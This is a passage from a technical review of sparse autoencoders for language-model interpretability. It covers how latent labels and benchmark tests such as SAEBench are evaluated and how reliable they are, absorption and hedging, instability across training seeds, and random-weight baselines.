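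McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down the choice. Picking one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. If n latents share a label, log₂ n bits of uncertainty remain after reading it. The remaining uncertainty averaged 2.85 bits over all latents, equivalent to choosing among about seven latents.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. *Sparse Feature Circuits* studied how verbs agree with their subjects, so many of its labels concern singular and plural. The latents also come from different layers and two different models, and a feature that persists through several layers should get the same label at each. But McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, because they tend to be short and generic. In a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary, he and colleagues measured how often such labels were very similar for latents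 with very different directions. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels by Claude and 3.7% for labels by *SAEExplainer*.

Detection scores don't reveal when one description fits several latents, because "plural nouns" can score well for every latent that responds to plural nouns. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a latent with its neighbours, the latents that are often active on the same text. For each neighbour, the judge sees pairs of texts, where one text activates only the latent and the other activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge says the description fits the latent's text better, so a description that fits both texts equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as detection. McCann has not yet tried it with a language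 model as the judge.

A proposal that takes less compute is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. But rewording the label from "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would remove the penalty without making the label more specific.

### How much evidence a label needs

Some latents may have no simple meaning. Meng and colleagues checked 200 random latents by hand in a *Gemma Scope 2* dictionary for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top-activating passages had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label on Neuronpedia, or 11.5% of the full sample. The study covered only top-activating passages for one dictionary at one layer, but it is a good reason to check a published label before relying on it.

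The problem affects some parts of a dictionary more than others. Meng and colleagues found good labels more often among the early latents, which Matryoshka training forces to be widely useful. Being widely useful is different from being active very often. As noted earlier, very frequent activation tends to make a latent harder to interpret.

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for a description. The last column applies them to the latent for locks in code.

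| Evidence | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Selected examples that activate the latent | Ten passages of code that contain locks |
| Moderate | Correct predictions on unseen text, both activating and non-activating | A high detection score with random negatives |
| Stronger | Tests with hard negatives and counterexamples, and a description that separates the latent from similar ones | The judge also rejects door locks, and code that activates only a neighbouring latent |

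Most labels come from an automated pipeline that shows a language model some activating passages, so without a score they have only weak support. A high detection or fuzzing score with random negatives gives them moderate support. But a high score may not be evidence that the latent reflects something the model being studied learned, because dictionaries trained on models with random weights can get similar scores, as a later section explains.

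The right test also depends on the label. If a latent represents plural nouns, it should stay active when "dogs" becomes "tables" and switch off when "dogs" becomes "dog". If it represents the word "forever", it doesn't have to respond to "always".

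## How is the quality of a sparse autoencoder measured, and can the measures be trusted?

The scores in the previous section rate the description of a single latent, but to choose between two autoencoders, researchers need to rate whole dictionaries. They have no list of the model's true features to check against, so they rely on proxies, which are quantities that should be high if the latents match the features. A proxy can be too noisy to distinguish two dictionaries, or it can reflect something other than quality.

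### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

The most common proxies come from the training objective. Researchers train autoencoders of one design at several sparsity levels and plot reconstruction quality against L0, the number of active latents. A design whose sparsity–fidelity curve lies above another's reconstructs better at the same L0.

One measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained:

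FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the mean activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is what one gets by always predicting the mean. Some papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU.

Another measure is delta loss, which is how much the model's loss in predicting the next token rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. FVU and delta loss can rank designs differently, as they did for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B.

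Many papers rescale delta loss into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H),

where H₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. This can make large differences look small. Suppose H is 2.0 and H₀ is 12.0. An autoencoder with H* = 2.1 recovers 99% of the loss, and one with H* = 2.2 recovers 98%, although the second does twice as much damage.

### Tests that use labelled concepts

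*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats a good sparsity–fidelity curve as necessary but not sufficient for a good autoencoder. The benchmark combines loss recovered with seven other tests, most of which use concepts that people have already labelled. It has become the standard way to compare autoencoders for language models.

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a concept, such as French text or a profession in a biography. It selects the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on them, and tests it on new texts. The original version uses five datasets. A variant added later, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the classifier by cross-validation, so its results depend less on any one dataset or setting.

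Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The training texts describe only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The program then sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased),

where each A is an accuracy, and A_unbiased comes from a classifier trained on balanced data. If the biased classifier's accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.71, and the unbiased one reaches 0.95, the score is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2.

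Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as dentists, architects and accountants. It sets the N latents that matter most for one class to zero and compares how much accuracy each classifier loses. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.10.

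Automated interpretation is a version of the detection test from the previous section. GPT-4o mini describes 1,000 random latents and uses each description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Ten of the passages are chosen at random. Since random passages rarely activate a latent, predicting that none of the 14 do would be right about 71% of the time.

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, the test replaces the values of selected latents at the word "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The disentanglement score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at preserving the rest.

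The absorption test looks for general latents that sometimes stay inactive when they should be active. It uses first letters because the right answer is easy to check. A classifier trained on the model's activations provides a direction for "starts with S". For each word, the test measures the share of that direction that comes from latents other than the main ones for S. If the main latents contribute 3 and the others 1, the word's absorption score is 0.25.

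The last test, unlearning, suppresses latents that are active on biology text. It measures how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while its accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

Karvonen and colleagues ran these tests on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The rankings depended on the test. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka came fifth. But over the usual range of L0, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, SCR and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. Wider dictionaries improved automated interpretation and loss recovered for all designs but worsened absorption and SCR for most.

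Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. The researchers suspect that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. They also advise against combining the measures into a single score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

### A benchmark with known features

When the tests disagree, researchers can use artificial data, where they know the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to provide such data. Each artificial activation has 768 numbers and is the sum of about 34 features from a list of 16,384 directions. The most common features appear in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%.

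The benchmark includes some of the structure that makes real features hard to separate. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent can't be present together, just as a dog and a bird are both animals but no animal is both. Some features also tend to occur together. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

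Two of the scores measure different parts of recovery:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. The program pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.
- The F1 score measures activity. If a latent is active on 100 inputs and 80 contain its feature, its precision is 0.8. If the feature occurs in 160 inputs, the latent's recall is 0.5. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62.

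A third score, uniqueness, is the number of distinct true features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the total number of latents. It falls when several latents track the same feature.

The benchmark reproduces several patterns known from language models. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal. Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but activate more often when the features were absent. The best autoencoder F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained directly on the activations. A later section examines this gap on real models.

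Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the size of the activations from 256 to 1,536 dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while the other designs explained less, but its MCC and F1 scores fell. Its flexible encoder seems to use chance overlaps between directions, so it can improve the reconstruction without finding the features.

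Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, as sparse autoencoders assume. A design that fails here is therefore unlikely to do well on a real model, but success here is weaker evidence that a design will work on one. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so it is hard to judge how realistic the benchmark's settings are.

### An audit of the tests

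*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the SAEBench tests except absorption and unlearning. Chanin also co-authored both benchmarks. The audit checked whether each test's scores are stable, agree with known features, and improve as an autoencoder trains.

For the stability check, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, changing only the test's random seed, so any difference in score must come from the test. The minimum reliable difference in the table is the gap in score that two dictionaries, each tested once, must exceed to differ significantly at the 95% level.

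For the comparison with known features, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on *SynthSAEBench* data and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and MCC. It leaves out automated interpretation, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

For the training check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B and tested them at 28 points during training.

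| Test | Score | Minimum reliable difference | Correlation with MCC | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 | – | Rises |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 | Rises |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | – | Rises |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | – | Rises |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | Falls for both BatchTopK autoencoders |
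| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls for all four |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | about 0.04 | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | Falls for all four |

With ten latents, the smallest reliable difference in TPP scores is larger than the score itself, and the score is unrelated to how well the autoencoder recovered the features. With 500 latents, the score correlates with recovery on artificial data, but on a real model it falls during training, as if the autoencoder were getting worse.

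SCR looks reasonable with ten latents on the main artificial dataset. But even there, a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions and their exact values, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strength varies, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each of these correlations is rough because it comes from only five trained autoencoders. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

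RAVEL's disentanglement score, the average of two components, is very stable. Each component varies more than ten times as much as the score, so their errors must largely cancel. Reporting only one component therefore gives a much less stable measure.

Sparse probing tracked the true directions fairly well, but it can't show which of several good dictionaries is best. When the probe could use 16 latents, it identified single features with over 99% accuracy on almost every trained autoencoder, even though the autoencoders' MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

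### Comparing similar autoencoders

Researchers usually compare small changes to one design, which is harder than comparing different designs. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many prefixes contributed to the loss at each training step. Chanin trained each variant three times from different random starting points, using 300 million tokens per run.

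Scores can differ between these autoencoders because of the variant, the random starting point, or when the researcher stops training. Chanin calculated how much of the variance in scores came from the variant. A share above 20% would occur by chance less than once in a thousand cases.

Only seven of the 34 metrics passed this threshold. Four were basic statistics, including the squared error and the share of live latents. The others were sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. For SCR with ten latents, the variant accounted for 9% of the variance, the starting point for 45%, and the stopping point for 46%. For nine metrics, each of the three sets of runs produced a different winner. This would happen 38% of the time if winners were random, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it shows that a comparison based on a single run can easily be misleading.

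The metrics also disagreed about the four variants. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders trained for longer. So the metrics broadly agree when comparing very different dictionaries but hardly agree on similar ones.

Chanin concludes that sae-probes is the most reliable of the tests, though squared error still separates autoencoders more clearly. The main weakness of sae-probes is that it uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each latent added another latent's direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Sparse probing and automated interpretation didn't change noticeably either, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A researcher who plans to steer a model with latents therefore needs a test that also depends on the decoder.

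### When a reported gain means nothing

Suppose a paper reports an SCR score of 0.195 with ten latents for its new design, compared with 0.174 for the old one. This is a 12% improvement, but each score comes from one run of the test.

In Chanin's repeated runs, the standard deviation s of this score was about 0.008. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s comes from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96:

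minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s ≈ 0.031.

The reported gain is 0.021, so the two designs could be equally good and still produce it. A gain of 0.040 would pass.

Averaging several runs of the test makes smaller gains detectable. With three runs per dictionary, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of 2.78 × √(2/3) × s, or about 0.018, and a gain of 0.021 would then count. (The paper's text gives 1.6s for this case, or about 0.013, which corresponds to the multiplier 1.96.)

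Passing the threshold shows only that these two dictionaries differ on this test. The old design might have scored higher if the researchers had trained it again from another starting point. To show that the new design is better, they need to train each design several times and run the test several times. The threshold also depends on the dictionary, since the standard deviation of this score ranged from 0.005 to 0.009 across four dictionaries.

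### What average scores leave out

Two sparse autoencoders can get similar scores even if their latents are mostly different. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. On many SAEBench tests, the autoencoders trained on less data scored close to the reference versions, and on absorption they often scored better. But for a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched a reference latent in both encoder and decoder direction after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

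The same study shows that the choice of training data can improve one score while worsening another. Training on activations that were far apart, rather than randomly chosen ones, raised automated interpretation scores in 79% of comparisons. It also made reconstruction worse, because the selection favoured unusually long activation vectors.

Averages can also hide which latents are hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that an average counts every latent equally, although a few latents account for much of the activity. They measured a latent's dominance as its share of the total activity on each input, averaged over inputs. They then compared the most dominant quarter of latents with the rest in more than 600 autoencoders.

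In the interpretability test, a language model reads a latent's description and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate it. Guessing would give the right order a sixth of the time. The average accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, and it did not appear in Gated or JumpReLU autoencoders. The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, meaning other latents with very similar decoder directions. In the median autoencoder, they had 1.64 times the average number.

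Ranking tests also catch errors that yes-or-no tests miss. Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial latents and wrote a false description of each, swapping what activates it strongly with what activates it moderately. The ranking test scored the correct description higher every time. Tests that only check whether the latent is active did so for at most 22 of the 80, because both descriptions cover the same passages.

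### What this means for claims that one design is better

Claims about reconstruction are the easiest to check, since squared error ranks autoencoders clearly and repeatably. But the matching-pursuit results show that better reconstruction can come with worse recovery of the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating reconstruction, feature recovery and preservation of the model's behaviour separately.

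The case for Matryoshka autoencoders is stronger than for most designs, but some of the original evidence is doubtful. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 latents for their main SCR results. At that setting, the Gemma Scope dictionary in the audit scored 0.263, so a 30% gain would be about 0.08, more than twice the minimum reliable difference. Noise in the test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the SCR scores of BatchTopK autoencoders fell by nearly 0.07 per billion training tokens, so the size of the gap also depends on when training stops. The absorption results are better evidence, as is *SynthSAEBench*, in which Matryoshka autoencoders recovered known features best.

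JumpReLU and BatchTopK nearly tie on artificial data, which fits the mixed results from language models in an earlier section, so there is little basis for calling either one better in general. Small gains on SCR or TPP from single training runs are not good evidence that one design is better than another.

Repeated training runs are feasible for small comparisons. Chanin's 12 Matryoshka runs took about 36 hours on an H100 GPU. Testing all the saved checkpoints in the audit took much longer, an estimated 500 to 650 GPU hours.

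## Do learned features correspond to real units inside the model?

A dictionary can do well on benchmarks even if its latents are not the units the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a set of real, or canonical, units should be unique, leave nothing out, and contain no unit that breaks down into smaller ones. Researchers have found that dictionaries have trouble meeting all three requirements. Others reply that the most common latents, at least, recur too reliably to be accidents of training.

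### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a wider dictionary, one latent can split into several, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A wider dictionary had three in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Feature splitting need not be a problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L in a Gemma Scope dictionary. Anyone who wants all the words that start with L can combine the two.

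Absorption, which an earlier section illustrated with punctuation and commas, is harder to notice because the general latent stays in the dictionary but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. The absorption study looked for it with first letters, as the SAEBench test does. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words and trained a linear probe on the activations to get a direction for each letter.

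In one layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't activate on "short", even though a probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which is specific to "short", activates instead.

On "short", latent 1085 carries the first-letter information instead of latent 6510. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it adds about as much of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's answer far more than doing the same to any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from its direction before setting the latent to zero.

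As in the comma example, training tends to produce this arrangement because using one latent along the sum of two directions is sparser than using two separate latents. The L1 penalty is also lower. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the single latent has a value of √2, or about 1.41, while the values of the two separate latents add up to 2.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both feature directions. So absorption can happen even when every feature is a direction and the dictionary has enough latents for all of them.

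The group found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. For example, a latent for deceptive behaviour could look reliable on most examples but miss the ones that have their own latents.

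### Hedging and the wrong L0

Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different distortion, caused by the reconstruction loss. If a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, its latents merge parts of correlated features.

To see why, suppose a dictionary has only one latent for two perpendicular features, a and b, each of strength 1 when present. Feature b is present in half the inputs that contain a, and never without a. If the latent points along a, it misses b half the time, so the average squared error on these inputs is 0.5. If it points along a + 0.62b, the average error falls to 0.19. Both options use one latent, so sparsity doesn't favor either one. But the latent along a + 0.62b adds some of b to every reconstruction, even when b is absent.

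Hedging decreases as dictionaries get wider, but absorption gets worse, so changing the width tends to exchange one problem for the other.

Whether latents match real features also depends on L0, the average number of latents active at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, describes a test on artificial data with an average of 11 features present at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, even an L0 of 1.8 caused mixing. Features that tend to occur together were mixed with the same sign, and features that tend to exclude each other were mixed with opposite signs.

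Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, or whether there is only one. *Qwen-Scope* provides dictionaries with 50 and with 100 active latents for the same layers. If there is a single true value, at most one of these can match it.

### No natural dictionary size

If latents were canonical units, dictionaries should stop changing once they are wide enough. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They insert a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel and adds information the smaller dictionary lacked; if it rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had.

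Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity serves as a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart has a similarity of only about 0.3.

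Part of the reconstruction error is concentrated on concepts for which the smaller dictionary lacks a latent. On inputs where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The pattern is similar on average across all 657 novel latents. A wider dictionary can therefore reduce this part of the error, but it may not be able to reduce other parts. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that not all of the error can be broken down into linear directions.

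Widening a dictionary can add missing features, but it can also replace simple features with combinations of them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, although colour and shape are the simpler units.

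To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the group trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and described each of 49,152 directions with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving out much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

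The parts closely resembled latents from an ordinary small dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete set of indivisible units, and advise researchers to choose the width that suits the task.

### Different random seeds

If a model had a single true set of features and training found it, two runs with different starting weights should produce the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in random seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximise total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

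Two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained in separate runs on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for dictionaries with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865, but the latent matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. Any single run therefore lacks some interpretable latents that appear in other runs.

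The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made dictionaries wider or allowed more active latents, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope release, so similar latents at neighbouring layers of that release may partly reflect the shared starting point.

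To investigate which latents fail to recur, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many other runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These results are more favourable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test ignored the encoder.

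Removing a set of stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable latents. The researchers removed more of the unstable ones because those are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Yet the unstable latents together span similar subspaces in different runs, so they are not just noise. The overlap suggests that each run learns different axes for the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The directions of the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of about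 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable latents.

The share of unstable latents fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives a theorem that suggests why. Runs on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, only one set of latents minimises the loss. If several sets minimise it equally well, more data won't determine which one a run learns.

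Researchers have tried to make different training runs learn more consistent features, for example by tying decoder directions to typical data points or by training on text generated by the model itself. Consistency also depends on the autoencoder's design. In the GPT-2 experiments, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar L0.

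### Concepts that are curves

Some concepts may not be single directions, which is one reason several dictionaries could do equally well. Engels and colleagues found a group of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. Usha Bhalla and colleagues study such cases in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). A manifold here is a curve or surface in activation space. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla's team argues that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid dictionaries, so we should expect different runs to disagree.

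Suppose a concept can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary covers the circle with n evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. No point is more than 180/n degrees from the nearest latent's direction, so the worst squared error is sin²(180°/n), or 0.15 with 8 latents and 0.04 with 16. Adding latents always reduces this error, so the concept keeps splitting as the dictionary grows. Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the worst error unchanged, so training with different seeds can produce different angles. Each latent then covers an arc of the circle, but the boundaries between arcs don't correspond to anything in the model.

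### Partly random dictionaries

Another test of the evidence for learned features is whether a dictionary that could not have learned them would produce the same evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first checked whether autoencoders that reconstruct artificial data well also recover the directions that make it up. The data combined 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and the autoencoders were given the correct width and L0.

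When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka all explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features.

This shows that an autoencoder can explain 71% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. The percentages depend on how many features are present at once relative to the number of dimensions. When 20 features with random directions are present in 100 dimensions, interference makes the activation's dot product with an absent feature vary with a standard deviation of about 0.45, while a present feature adds about 1. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 for *SynthSAEBench*,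 where autoencoders recovered the features considerably better. Nobody knows which of the two setups is closer to a real model.

The group then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near random values. A frozen decoder or encoder keeps its random starting directions. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The table shows results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Sparse probing uses a single latent, and RAVEL is the fact-editing test from the previous section.

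| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on automated interpretation and the fully trained one 0.90. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL, so Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they say that the partly random dictionaries match trained ones. But many of the gaps are small, and a test of whether a dictionary has found the model's features should separate it from a random one by a wide margin.

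These baselines can still learn a great deal. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can learn when each latent should be active. The random directions in the table's frozen decoder also came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the decoder started with some information about the model. When the encoder is frozen, the decoder and the thresholds can be trained. Even a random encoder direction may respond to related texts, since these tend to have similar activations.

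The soft-frozen decoder has the most freedom. If r is a latent's starting direction, the latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random r is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so u can point almost exactly at the feature. The latent's similarity with the feature can therefore reach about 0.6, nearly 30 times what is typical for two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. That makes a near-exact match practically impossible, but a partial match is available to every latent. The encoder is also unrestricted.

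Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the largest possible similarity to about 0.3. Explained variance fell to 0.691 and the RAVEL score to 0.681, while the sparse probing score barely changed, at 0.637. A dictionary can therefore do fairly well on these tests even when its directions are mostly random, but the experiment doesn't show that a fully trained dictionary has failed to find features. Korznikov and colleagues make the same distinction and describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods.

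### Models with random weights

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random, untrained weights and still got latents with plausible automatic descriptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the descriptions' average scores were similar to those for trained models in several of the settings tested. A high description score alone therefore does not show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

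The latents can still be meaningful, because a random transformer still receives real text and its activations depend on the tokens in it. So a latent for the word "short" can accurately describe the input in both models. Many of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found in a model with shuffled weights were of this kind.

Stability across seeds distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones better than detection scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents recurred across runs, although detection scores could still be high. Latents therefore recur in the trained GPT-2 partly because of what the model learned, not only because of the text or the autoencoder.

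### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the idea that models have a definite set of features. The paper assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed list of M. It also assumes that the atoms are distinct enough to identify which ones are present from the activation. If all combinations of K atoms can occur, the list is essentially unique. Any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs.

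Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, so the main result, which the authors call the recovery principle, concerns incomplete ones. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m latents with a nearly optimal loss recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C T(m),

where C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. The theorem also requires the dictionary to use the right number of active latents, and every atom to occur sometimes without each of the others. A further theorem covers hierarchies, where a specific atom always comes with a general one. The researchers checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

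The guarantee is weak in practice. If the share of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, m. For a dictionary of 131,072, that number is about 360 times an unknown constant. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

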